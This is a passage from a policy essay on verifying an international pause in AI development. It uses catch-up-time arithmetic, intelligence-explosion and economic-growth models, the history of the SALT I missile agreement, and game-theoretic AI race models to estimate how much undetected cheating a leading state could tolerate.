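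This timeline may also be too short for a small secret programme. In the model, the programme grows along with the follower's whole stock of chips, but a real hidden cluster would hardly grow if states could track new chips reliably.

Growth in declared chips would still matter if the follower stopped hiding and took over its own monitored data centres for a breakout. Inspectors would notice quickly, but the leader would need time to restart, and the follower would have far more chips than at the start of the pause.

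### When AI speeds up AI research

Catch-up time could also fall as AI takes over more of AI research. Suppose the capability of the best models doubles every four months. A leader that is six months ahead then has 2^(6/4), or about 2.8 times, the follower's capability. If research became five times faster, capability would double every 0.8 months, and six months of progress would multiply it by 2^(6/0.8), or about 180.

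What happens to the lead depends on when each country speeds up.

| When research becomes five times faster | Leader's capability relative to follower's | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|
| In neither country | 2.8 times | 6 months |
| In each country when its models reach a certain level | 180 times | 6 months |
| In both countries on the same day | 2.8 times | 1.2 months |

If each country has to build its own automated researchers, the follower gets them six months late. By then the leader is 180 times more capable than the follower, although its lead measured in months between comparable models is still six months. If the follower steals the leader's automated researchers, or the leader publishes how to build them, both could speed up at the same time. The leader would then still be 2.8 times more capable, but the follower could make up that difference in 1.2 months.

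While both countries keep developing AI, compounding increases the ratio of the leader's capability to its rival's or leaves it unchanged. But if the leader stops when it is 2.8 times ahead and its rival secretly continues at five times the old speed, the rival catches up in 1.2 months instead of six. A leader that stopped only once it was 180 times ahead would have six months before the rival caught up, or 30 months if the rival still worked at the old speed.

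A leader might therefore prefer to sign after its research has sped up, when its margin is larger. By then it might already have built the systems that the agreement was meant to prevent.

The inequality measures gains in months of progress at a particular speed, so a faster programme can make the same gain in less time. In the earlier example, a hidden programme needed six months to make the three-month gain that a state with an eight-month lead could tolerate. If the programme became five times faster, the tolerable gain would be the same, but inspectors and the leader would have only 1.2 months, or about five weeks, to find the programme and respond.

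A hidden programme may not be able to speed up this much. It would need AI good enough to do the research, and enough chips to run both the automated researchers and their experiments. It could steal the AI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, expects foreign governments to prioritise stealing any American model that can fully automate AI research, and says AI companies cannot currently stop well-resourced states from taking their model weights. A small programme would find it harder to get the chips, but one near the top of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten consider possible might not.

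### Whether small leads grow or wash out

The example assumes a fixed increase in speed, but faster research could also produce better automated researchers, which would speed up research again. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, examines whether this could happen through better training methods and model designs, without any new chips. Progress by this route could be especially rapid because it avoids the delays of building chip factories. Forethought expects that soon after AI can automate AI research, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

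Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, compare an explosion driven only by software with slower ones that also involve improving chip technology or expanding the whole supply of chips. They think the software-only explosion would probably concentrate power in one country or company. If an explosion also required chip production and the rest of the supply chain, its effects would spread across many countries and industries. The difference also matters for verification, because a secret programme would have trouble hiding new chip factories, but inspectors could easily miss better software running on chips it already had.

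Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks a similar question about whole economies. When two economies grow at the same constant rate, the ratio between them never changes. But if AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, so a larger economy may grow faster. One equation for this, with Y₀ as the starting size and k as a constant, is

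**Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)**

Suppose one country starts with twice the output of another. When the larger economy has doubled, it is three times the size of the smaller one, and when it has reached five times its starting size, it is six times as large as the smaller one. This equation describes how a modest lead might grow, though real economies could not follow it for long, because output would become infinite at a definite date.

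Trade weakens this argument because countries that trade grow together. If the United States had 25 per cent of world output, the countries producing the other 75 per cent could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought considers this plausible for the United States after it develops AI that can do most human work. Britain's share of the world economy grew about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar change in the American share would bring it to around 70 per cent.

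Forethought takes more seriously the objection that the leader's technology will spread to other countries. When OpenAI announced o1, for example, even the chart it published showing how performance improved with more computing power made similar systems easier to build. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology.

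Diffusion might also slow. In a LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter argued that once AIs do all the research, no humans will know the sensitive details, so there will be no one to leak them or to spy on. On this view, a head start of a few months might be enough. But this assumes that the leader can stop its AIs from leaking and protect them against cyberattacks, which IFP's assessment of current security suggests would take a lot of work.

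*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, models the same question using two competing economies. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they own. Thousands of simulations with different assumptions produced two broad outcomes. The economies converged when copying or slow investment outweighed the leader's advantages, but even a modest lead grew into extreme dominance when the feedback was strong enough.

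A lead could grow because AI improves itself, because wider use of AI produces data for better models, or because profits pay for more hardware. An accompanying post, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, cautions that the economic model covers income gaps, not military power, and that its results are not calibrated forecasts.

A pause on research might not stop these economic feedbacks. The leader could keep selling its existing models and investing the profits, so its economic lead might grow even as its rival's catch-up time fell.

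Sytsma also finds that a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small. A follower that expects the gap to grow therefore has a reason to cheat early, even though the leader then has the most time to respond. A near-peer could tolerate less cheating than the simple inequality suggests, because a rival that got ahead by only a month might stay ahead permanently.

### Evidence of acceleration in 2026

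In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. IFP reviewed one claim behind the letter, that these companies are close to fully automating AI research, and found some empirical support for it.

Some of the best evidence is about engineering, where Anthropic reports that its models now significantly outperform humans at speeding up AI training in the same amount of time. Evidence about choosing which experiments to run is less clear. On one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 per cent, while two human researchers managed 23 per cent in a similar time of five to seven days. Two people are a very small comparison group, and in both cases Anthropic was testing its own models.

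These results also do not show that AI as a whole is improving faster. Automating some tasks may leave researchers waiting for chips or experimental results. Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a new, higher trend, but IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. IFP adds that even full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress, because compute is limited and research has diminishing returns.

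The fivefold acceleration in the worked example is therefore still hypothetical, but it is reasonable to plan for in an agreement lasting several years. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI handles long tasks, used a simple model to forecast that AI will do more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032, and the pause in Plan A would not begin until 2035.

### Terms that change over time

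The simplest remedy is to shorten the inspectors' deadline as the pause goes on. A 12-month deadline for finding a secret programme would be barely adequate on the first day. After a year it would be too long, because the rival would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and an inspector who took ten months would meet the deadline but find the programme too late.

Gan recommends a detection standard that tightens over time. If the leader needed two months to restart, the time limit for inspectors to find a secret programme would fall from 10 months at the start of the pause to 6.6 months after one year and 3.7 months after two. A leader that wanted to keep a reserve would have to set shorter limits.

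Stricter deadlines cost more. In the main example, inspections would have to become about 17 per cent cheaper for both countries to accept the monitoring needed at month 24, which seems achievable for a technology at such an early stage. But that reduction would cover only enough monitoring to deter cheating. Keeping the chance of successful cheating below 10 per cent would take 0.40 discoveries a month by month 24, up from 0.19 at the start.

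The countries could also agree to end the pause earlier. When less time remains than a cheater needs to catch up, the scheduled restart protects the leader even if inspectors find nothing. Gan's figures imply that a pause of about 26 months would stay supportable throughout. At month 18.9, it would have 6.9 months left, which is the time the follower would need to catch up.

Renewing the pause at month 26 would not restore the original catch-up time of 12 months, because the chips bought in the meantime would still be there. The second pause would begin with a catch-up time of a little over five months, which is less than the critical window.

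A cap on chips would let countries replace broken chips but stop them from building up a larger reserve of computing power for a later breakout. In the earlier example of two equal countries for which a 12-month lead is decisive, a cheater would then need about 17 months to gain that lead, whether it started on the first day or two years later.

But a cap on chips does not stop algorithms from improving. If better algorithms are equivalent to more compute and keep improving threefold a year, the response window under the cap would still fall to about five months after two years. IFP says training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year, which would reduce the window to less than two months.

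The level of the cap would also be contentious. Freezing both countries' stocks would preserve the leader's compute advantage, so the follower might refuse. Setting the same cap for both would remove that advantage, which the leader's margin partly depends on.

Gan also proposes making the agreement more valuable instead of making cheating harder. The two countries would commit to the same amount of safety research, and inspectors would check that as well. In the example, this reduces the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10 to 6.8 per cent. Both countries then have more to lose from a breach and are willing to spend more on monitoring, so cooperation lasts until month 25.5 instead of 18.9. If the follower cheated anyway, it could still catch up just as quickly, so the leader would be no safer.

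The governments could schedule reviews to recalculate catch-up time and adjust the rules. Besides chip counts, they would need to know how much of their AI research was automated. IFP wants companies to publish information on this, and suggests setting thresholds in advance for when automated research should trigger restrictions. Crossing such a threshold could also trigger an early review. Without one, if research became five times faster just after a six-monthly review, a secret programme running at that speed could make two and a half years of ordinary progress before the next review.

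## SALT I: unequal missile numbers and the American lead in warheads

In May 1972 the United States signed an arms agreement that allowed the Soviet Union 38 per cent more long-range missile launchers than the United States. The Nixon administration accepted this because the United States was ahead in warheads, accuracy and bombers. The agreement limited none of these, so the American lead could shrink without either side cheating, and it did shrink over the next few years.

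### What the agreement limited

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced the agreement. The two governments called it the Interim Agreement because it would last only five years, while they negotiated a more complete one. It counted launchers, meaning the underground silos and submarine tubes that hold long-range missiles.

The SALT I Interim Agreement prohibited both sides from starting new fixed launchers for land-based missiles after 1 July 1972, which froze the existing numbers. Its articles contain no totals, but Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021), which reprints the text with a commentary, puts them at 1,054 for the United States and an estimated 1,618 for the Soviet Union, including silos still under construction. A protocol set ceilings for submarines.

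| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers, 1972 | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers, 1972 | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Ceiling on submarine launchers | 710 | 950 |

A side could go above its 1972 number of submarine launchers only by retiring an equal number of older launchers, so the totals could not grow.

The agreement did not cover bombers, mobile land-based missiles or the nuclear forces of America's allies. The United States had about 550 heavy bombers, 110 of them in storage, and the Soviet Union had 140, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council* from March 1973.

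SALT I's most important omission was a limit on the number of warheads per missile. The United States was fitting its missiles with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. The Soviet Union had not yet tested MIRVs.

### Why the Nixon administration accepted fewer missiles

*Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) gives one version of the administration's case. It is an unofficial copy of notes that the website hosting them attributes to the office of Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser. It compares the agreement with what would probably happen without one, as Meyer later recommended. The United States had no plans for more land-based missiles, and its next missile submarine could not be ready before 1978. The Soviet Union was building eight or nine submarines a year and could have had more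 than 80 modern ones, with over 1,000 missiles, in five years. The freeze limited it to 62 submarines and 950 missiles, and did not stop the United States from building anything it had planned.

The notes also claim an American lead in warheads but give no total for either side. They do say that MIRVs would increase the number of warheads on Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, from about 1,100 to 2,100 without any new silos.

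By a rough calculation, MIRVs let the United States hit more separate targets than the Soviet Union despite having fewer launchers. Without MIRVs, the 2,358 Soviet missiles could hit at most 2,358 targets. With 2,100 Minuteman warheads and only one warhead on each of its 656 submarine missiles, the United States could hit 2,756. Each submarine missile that the navy replaced with the new Poseidon, which carried ten MIRVs, would add nine more targets.

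The administration also thought some launchers mattered less than others. According to the notes, Soviet submarine missiles were not large or accurate enough to threaten American silos, and American submarines were quieter and spent more of their time on station. Kissinger told the National Security Council in March 1973 that "we agreed to give the Soviets quantitative advantages in return for our qualitative advantage".

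Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, felt that the two countries were roughly equal in strategic strength when they signed SALT I, according to Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente*. A Defense Department history defines such parity as either side being able to suffer a devastating first strike and still do unacceptable damage in return. A country that wants only this ability to retaliate does not need as many launchers as its rival.

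The administration also expected to maintain its lead by building new weapons. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defence, told senators that the United States would still have an adequate deterrent after five years if Congress approved the new weapons he had recommended. Only one of three programmes he named, the Trident submarine, was still viable when the five years ended, according to the Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979).

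### Jackson's objection

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat with a strong interest in defence, objected to the unequal numbers. Kissinger's office seems to have expected the criticism. According to the notes, critics would say that the Soviet Union could catch up in MIRVs but the United States could not catch up in missiles. The agreement guaranteed the Soviet advantage in missiles for five years, whereas the American lead in warheads would last only until Soviet engineers mastered MIRVs.

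The size of Soviet missiles made this more worrying. Together, the Soviet land-based missiles could carry about four times as much weight as the American ones. James Schlesinger, then director of the CIA, told the March 1973 meeting that with American technology the Soviet Union could put 20 warheads on each of its largest missiles and six on each smaller one, for a total of about 12,000. He thought 12 on each of the largest and three on each smaller one more likely, because the Soviets would probably design their force to destroy American silos.

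Secretary of State William Rogers said that if the Soviets kept their advantage in payload, "we will always have to be ahead in technology". Vice President Spiro Agnew warned his colleagues not to count on staying ahead.

People also judged the agreement against different baselines. As the strategist William Van Cleave explained to the Senate in July 1972 (testimony reprinted in National Institute for Public Policy, 2022), supporters compared the agreed levels with those they expected in five years without an agreement, and purposely ignored the levels at the start of the talks. Their case therefore depended on a forecast of how much the Soviet Union would have built. Even according to the briefing notes, the Soviet Union may not have intended to build more land-based missiles.

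Officials rejected the charge that they had accepted numerical inferiority. In a 1973 briefing published by CVCE (2003), a European history archive, one said that both sides had frozen their forces at levels foreseeable over the five years anyway. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the freeze had stopped a large Soviet build-up.

Congress approved the agreement in a joint resolution that became law on 30 September 1972 (*Congressional Joint Resolution on the Interim Agreement*, 1973). Jackson's amendment to the resolution asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union.

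Equal ceilings might not have given the United States more missiles. When Kissinger wondered in March 1973 whether a right to build up to the Soviet level would be real or theoretical, Nixon answered that "it sure is theoretical". Two friendly senators had just told him that the Senate wanted to cut defence spending.

### How the lead shrank

Schlesinger told the same meeting that the Soviet Union would need about two and a half years from its first MIRV tests to begin deployment, and could have a large force by the early 1980s. The tests began later in 1973. According to Time, American officials had thought the Soviets were five years away from developing MIRVs. Schlesinger still did not expect the Soviets to match the American inventory before the mid-1980s.

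In 1972 Laird told senators that the agreement had curbed Soviet missile deployments. The agreement stopped the Soviet Union from adding silos, but Article IV allowed both sides to modernise and replace the missiles inside them. The Heritage Foundation's paper says that in 1974 the Soviet Union deployed the first of four new types of land-based missile, three of which had MIRVs.

The United States could perhaps have protected its lead by agreeing to limit MIRVs before the Soviets had tested any. During SALT I it proposed limits on testing and deployment, which were the easiest activities to observe from outside. The Soviet Union wanted limits on production and deployment, but would not accept the on-site inspections that the Americans thought such limits required.

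Nixon had not wanted to restrict the American programme in its early days. Kissinger told his colleagues in 1973 that this had been "a very wise decision", but *Diverting the Arms Race*, a working paper from the Wilson Center research institute in Washington, calls American policy on MIRVs a mistake. By the time of the March meeting, officials thought they had about 18 months before Soviet tests would make a limit impossible to verify. A state that is behind has little reason to accept a freeze that would make its disadvantage permanent, and Rogers expected the Soviets to demand that they be allowed to keep testing while the Americans stopped, because the Americans were already ahead.

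### The dispute over heavier missiles

The agreement prohibited both sides from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but did not define "heavy". The American delegation announced that it would count any missile "significantly" larger than the largest existing light missile as heavy, but the Soviet Union never accepted this definition.

The two sides did agree that silo dimensions would not grow by more than 10 to 15 per cent, but never settled whether the limit applied to one dimension or all of them. A silo that is 15 per cent deeper has 15 per cent more volume. If it is also 15 per cent wider, it has 52 per cent more, because 1.15³ is about 1.52.

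In 1974 the Soviet Union began replacing a light missile, the SS-11, with the SS-19, which was more than 60 per cent larger in volume. Laird had told Jackson that the agreement would allow an increase of only about 30 per cent. The SS-19 could carry 7,000 pounds, compared with 1,800 for the SS-11, according to the Ford Library's *Minutes National Security Council Meeting* (1975).

At that meeting in March 1975, CIA officials told President Ford that some silos had become 15 per cent deeper but also narrower. Soviet engineers had made room for the larger missile mainly by using the existing space better. Kissinger thought this was legal and pointed out that the United States could do the same with its next missile.

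Schlesinger, by then secretary of defence, said unilateral statements "make you feel good, but not much else". He found it ironic that only the United States could violate the American definition of a heavy missile, since no one else had accepted it. Another official at the meeting said Jackson had predicted exactly what the Soviets would do.

### Equal ceilings at Vladivostok

In July 1974 negotiators discussed extending the Interim Agreement for two or three years and letting the United States have more missiles with MIRVs to make up for its smaller total number of missiles. They found it very difficult to agree how large an advantage in MIRVs would balance a given disadvantage in launchers, according to a press briefing in the Ford Library. Both countries also had new weapons on the way, which would have changed the value of any such trade.

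Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on equal limits instead when they met in Vladivostok that November. Each side could have 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could carry missiles with MIRVs. According to their joint statement, also in the Ford Library, the new treaty would run from October 1977 to the end of 1985.

Those dates may help explain why the United States gave up its claim to a larger number of MIRVs while it was still well ahead. The treaty would run until about when Schlesinger expected the Soviet Union to catch up, so an agreement that depended on the American lead might have become unacceptable before it expired. This was less of a risk for the Interim Agreement, which lasted only five years.

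Equal numbers did not satisfy Jackson. In the March 1975 meeting, Kissinger complained that Jackson had thought the SALT I numbers were too low and now thought the new ones were too high.

### How much cheating would have mattered

In 1972 the administration relied mainly on its ability to detect cheating. The agreement did not provide for inspectors, but it prohibited each side from interfering with the other's satellites or deliberately hiding weapons from them. According to The Space Review, Richard Helms, then director of the CIA, said that confidence in intelligence estimates had allowed Nixon to sign. Kissinger also relied on deterrence, telling members of Congress that a country that broke the agreement would also endanger "a broad political relationship." Neither official said how many hidden missiles the United States could accept, or that its lead in warheads would let it accept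 more.

In March 1975, Ford's advisers came closer to discussing how much undetected cheating the United States could tolerate. The Soviet Union was building large silos that looked like launch control centres but might also be able to hold missiles. William Colby, Schlesinger's successor at the CIA, said that converting them would take six months and could produce about 150 extra launchers, a number which "would not be trivial". Ford asked whether the United States would notice in time, but censors removed the answers from the published minutes. His advisers doubted that the Soviets planned to convert the silos, because the Soviets had installed expensive tunnels and electronics that a missile silo would not need.

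Colby's 150 silos would have added about 6 per cent to the 2,358 permitted launchers. If each had held an SS-11, they would have added 270,000 pounds of payload. The Soviet Union could have added as much legally by replacing 52 SS-11s with SS-19s, since each replacement added 5,200 pounds. Even if all 150 silos had held SS-19s, about 200 legal replacements would have added the same payload.

The American lead would probably have helped with the response. According to the 1972 notes, the United States could have added nearly 1,000 warheads by fitting MIRVs to the rest of its Minuteman missiles, and another 1,500 to 2,000 on submarines by accepting a shorter range. Either addition would have exceeded the 450 warheads the Soviets could have deployed by putting three in each of the 150 silos. The agreement already permitted these additions, so the United States could have made them without withdrawing.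 Withdrawal required six months' notice, and the Soviets could have finished the conversion in that time.

This is the best support SALT I gives to the idea that a state with a lead can tolerate more undetected cheating, but the calculation is mine, and the officials did not make it in either set of minutes. Even if the United States had matched the number of Soviet warheads, additional Soviet warheads would still have threatened American silos.

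The United States asked for stricter verification as its lead shrank. In *Meeting of the National Security Council*, Kissinger (1975) listed four major issues for Ford after Vladivostok, the first of which was how to verify limits on MIRVs. Satellite photographs could show a silo but not how many warheads were on the missile inside, so the Americans wanted rules for counting missiles by type. By July the Soviet Union had agreed to count missiles that it had tested with both MIRVs and single warheads, which Kissinger (1975) called a major move in *National Security Council Meeting on SALT Issues*.

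Schlesinger had concluded from the SS-19 dispute that future agreements needed more precise terms. The 1972 agreement counted a land-based missile if its range exceeded the shortest distance between the two countries' mainland borders. SALT II, the treaty signed in 1979, added a figure for that distance, 5,500 kilometres (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*). By then American officials had accepted the SS-19 as the heaviest of the light missiles.

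The tolerance argument predicts this, since a state with a smaller lead should need better verification. But SALT II also limited weapons that were harder to observe, so the United States would probably have wanted stricter rules even if its lead had not changed.

A 1978 government report conceded that some cheating under SALT II might go undetected, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*. The following year, Harold Brown's test of adequate verification allowed for some undetected cheating.

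*Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a paper by a critic of SALT II held in the CIA's archive, argues that analysing evidence and enforcing compliance were bigger problems than collecting evidence. For example, American intelligence measured the SS-19 missile well enough, but the government still could not call it a violation.

SALT I is therefore better evidence on whether a leader can tolerate an inequality that a treaty permits than on whether it can tolerate cheating. The assumption that nothing else would use up the American margin proved wrong. A declassified study from the NRO, the American spy-satellite agency, warned that dangers could arise even if both sides fully complied. It said that the weapon features the agreements barred them from concealing were a shrinking share of those that affected strategic stability.

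### Where the comparison with AI fails

American officials disagreed about what the missile numbers meant, but they could count launchers and estimate how many warheads each missile could carry. They put the number of Soviet land-based launchers at 1,618, whereas *Red Lines* could only estimate that China was three to 12 months behind in AI.

The United States also had warning before the Soviets caught up. A MIRV has to be tested in flight, and the United States could watch Soviet missile tests from outside Soviet territory. In March 1973 it knew that the Soviets had not yet flight-tested a MIRV, so it expected the first deployment to be at least two and a half years away. An AI developer, by contrast, can train and test a model inside a closed building, so the first visible sign of progress may be a finished model.

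A hidden cluster of chips also differs from a hidden force of missiles because it would become more useful each year as algorithms improved. If the Soviet Union had hidden 150 missiles in 1972 and left them alone, it would have had the same 150 aging missiles in 1977.

A treaty that froze the number of AI chips but let states replace old ones with new ones would allow computing power to grow, much as replacing missiles let the Soviets increase their payload. Setting the limit in H100-equivalents instead of chips would prevent this. In the 1975 meeting, Fred Iklé, director of the American arms control agency, wanted for a similar reason to define heavy missiles by the weight they could carry. Kissinger replied that the Soviets would never accept it.

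## What race models say about gaps, safety and cheating

A secret AI programme could cause an accident that harmed other countries, even if it never came close to overtaking the leader. The premise that cheating harms the leader only by weakening its relative position omits this risk. That premise fits a hidden Soviet missile better, because the missile would have threatened the United States mainly by changing the balance of forces.

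Game theorists have modelled how the gap between AI developers affects the care they take over safety. Most of these models describe open races with no agreement, but a state that secretly keeps developing AI in breach of an agreement is also racing, so the models suggest how careful it would be.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

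In the model, a working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Losing to a rival whose AI works is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that an enmity of 0.4 means a rival's victory is 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the model gives

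**leader's safety = gap / e**

up to a maximum of 1. The gap is the difference in capability between the best team and the second-best. To win, the second team would have to be less safe than the leader by slightly more than the gap, so winning would be worth the leader's safety minus the gap. Losing would be worth 1 − e times the leader's safety. The two are equal when the leader's safety is gap / e. If the leader were any safer, its rival would do better by cutting corners and overtaking it.

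Suppose that complete safety would delay a team by ten months and that enmity is 0.8. A six-month lead is then a gap of 0.6, and the leader's safety is 0.6 / 0.8, or 75 per cent. To win, the rival would have to cut its own safety to 15 per cent, and winning at that level would be worth no more to it than losing ((1 − 0.8) × 0.75 = 0.15). With a two-month lead, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 / 0.8, or 25 per cent.

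| Lead | Leader's safety | Safety at which the rival could just win | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 25% | 5% | 75% |
| 6 months | 75% | 15% | 25% |
| 8 months | 100% | 20% | 0% |

Halving enmity has the same effect on the leader's safety as doubling the lead. Bova and colleagues suggest that AI companies could reduce enmity by promising to give away part of any enormous profits. In their version of the model, enmity halves if the winner gives half its gains to causes that every company values as highly as winning.

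### What a secret gain would do

Armstrong and colleagues did not model cheating, but one can extend their example to include it. The leader is as safe as it can be without tempting its rival to overtake, so it has used its whole six-month lead on safety and has no margin left. If the rival secretly gains three months, the rival can win with a safety level of just under 45 per cent.

| Situation | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
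|---|---|---|---|
| No secret gain | Leader | 75% | 25% |
| Secret gain that the leader does not notice | Rival | 45% | 55% |
| Secret gain that the leader notices in time | Leader | 37.5% | 62.5% |

If the leader notices the rival's gain, it protects its position by cutting back on its own safety, which makes a disaster more likely. Discovering the cheating would make the world safer only if it led the rival to stop, or if the leader had some response other than speeding up.

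A government that wants to use part of its lead for safety work therefore has to subtract that time from the secret gain it can tolerate from a rival. In the earlier example, a state with an eight-month lead could tolerate a secret gain of three months. If it also wanted two months to make its next system safe, it could tolerate a gain of only one month. If both sides keep to a pause, the leader can do safety research without losing any of its lead.

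### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when teams draw their capabilities at random from a range. The table shows results from their formulas for three cases. A range of 2 means that the strongest possible team leads the weakest by twice as much as a team gives up by being completely safe.

| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
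|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, range 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, range 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, range 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is safest in every case when teams know nothing about their chances. Two such teams gain little by cutting corners, whereas a team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to do so. When teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take the risks, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. The race can therefore be either more or less dangerous than when every team's capabilities are public.

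More teams usually make a race more dangerous, partly because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and the range of capabilities is wide, because extra teams then make it less likely that a weak and reckless team will win.

In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If a state's score is higher than its rival's by some advantage, then

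**chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × advantage))**

The number m measures how decisive the race is. With an advantage of 0.3, a state wins 57 per cent of the time if m is 1 and 86 per cent if m is 6.

When states know only their own capabilities, or not even those, risk always rises with decisiveness unless the risk is zero. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove only that, when states know each other's capabilities, risk is higher in an extremely decisive race than in one that depends almost entirely on luck. In their main numerical example, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge if m is above 6 and safer if m is below 6.

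Inspectors who verify an agreement by testing each side's models also reveal how close the two sides are. Both might relax if one turned out to be far ahead. But if they learned that they were nearly level and the agreement then collapsed, the resulting race could be more dangerous than if neither had known.

A state that wrongly thinks it is behind may also take unnecessary risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 1957 US Air Force estimate that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959. The United States rushed to build its own, then learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had four, compared with 40 American missiles. The example fits the model only loosely, because the danger came more from the arms build-up than from careless engineering.

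### The laggard's gamble

In Armstrong's model, a longer lead never makes the winner less careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that a gap can be more dangerous than a tie.

In one model, two states gradually learn about a risky technology. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. A state that has fully mastered the technology can use it without risk. Until then, its use of the technology can cause a disaster that harms both states.

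One of the paper's examples shows why catching up can make a laggard more careful. While behind, the laggard might make an attempt with an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a 3 per cent chance of winning. If it caught up first, it could use an equally powerful version with a 1 per cent chance of disaster and a 13 per cent chance of winning. The first attempt makes sense only if the state considers losing almost as bad as a disaster.

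The exact result depends on enmity multiplied by the chance (14 per cent in the example) that one attempt with the laggard's version ends the race, whether in victory or disaster.

- If the product is no more than twice the risk of the better-understood version, there is no risk of disaster in either a tie or a gap.
- If it is higher than that but below a second threshold, a tie is more dangerous.
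- Above the second threshold, a gap is more dangerous.

Stafford and colleagues prove this for cases where the better-understood version is safe enough, the most powerful version has an intermediate risk, and learning is slow enough or fast enough. They also assume the two states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium, so real states could end up in a more dangerous one.

A laggard with very little chance of winning gives up, so a very long lead can be safe. A laggard is dangerous when it is hostile and capable enough to have some hope of winning. It is hard to say whether China is in that position. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they warn the United States against provoking it to do so.

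The leader could also give the laggard a reason not to gamble. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

Safety research can backfire in the model of Stafford and colleagues. In an example with low enmity, both states always use the most powerful version of their AI if its risk of disaster is below about 17 per cent. If the risk is slightly higher, the laggard may hold off, and the total chance of disaster falls. Research that reduced the risk from 18 to 16 per cent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Gan's proposal that both countries commit to more safety research would be safest if it greatly reduced the risk, or if the agreement still prevented them from using the most powerful systems.

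### A leader that waits

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies would slow down without government intervention.

In the model, each company can advance at any speed from zero to full speed. A safety level, which represents the state of safety research, rises at a fixed fraction g of full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced company is at or below this level, but above it, a disaster that would end both companies' profits could happen at any time. Pacing means staying at the safety level as it rises, and racing means advancing at full speed.

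A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. If both companies slow from full speed to g, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A company that slows alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps advancing. What the companies do depends on how these two amounts compare with the rate at which disasters would occur in a race:

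- If the disaster rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If it is between the two amounts, or equal to either, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

These results apply to companies whose choices depend only on their current positions. In one example, Fudenberg and Koh set α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1. If time is in years and the disaster rate is constant, these boundaries correspond to a 39 per cent and a 63 per cent chance of disaster in the first year. They are so high because the example makes progress very profitable. If safety research advanced at 90 per cent of full speed instead of half, the boundaries would fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

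In the middle range, both companies usually prefer pacing but can still end up racing, because neither gains by slowing down if it expects the other to keep racing.

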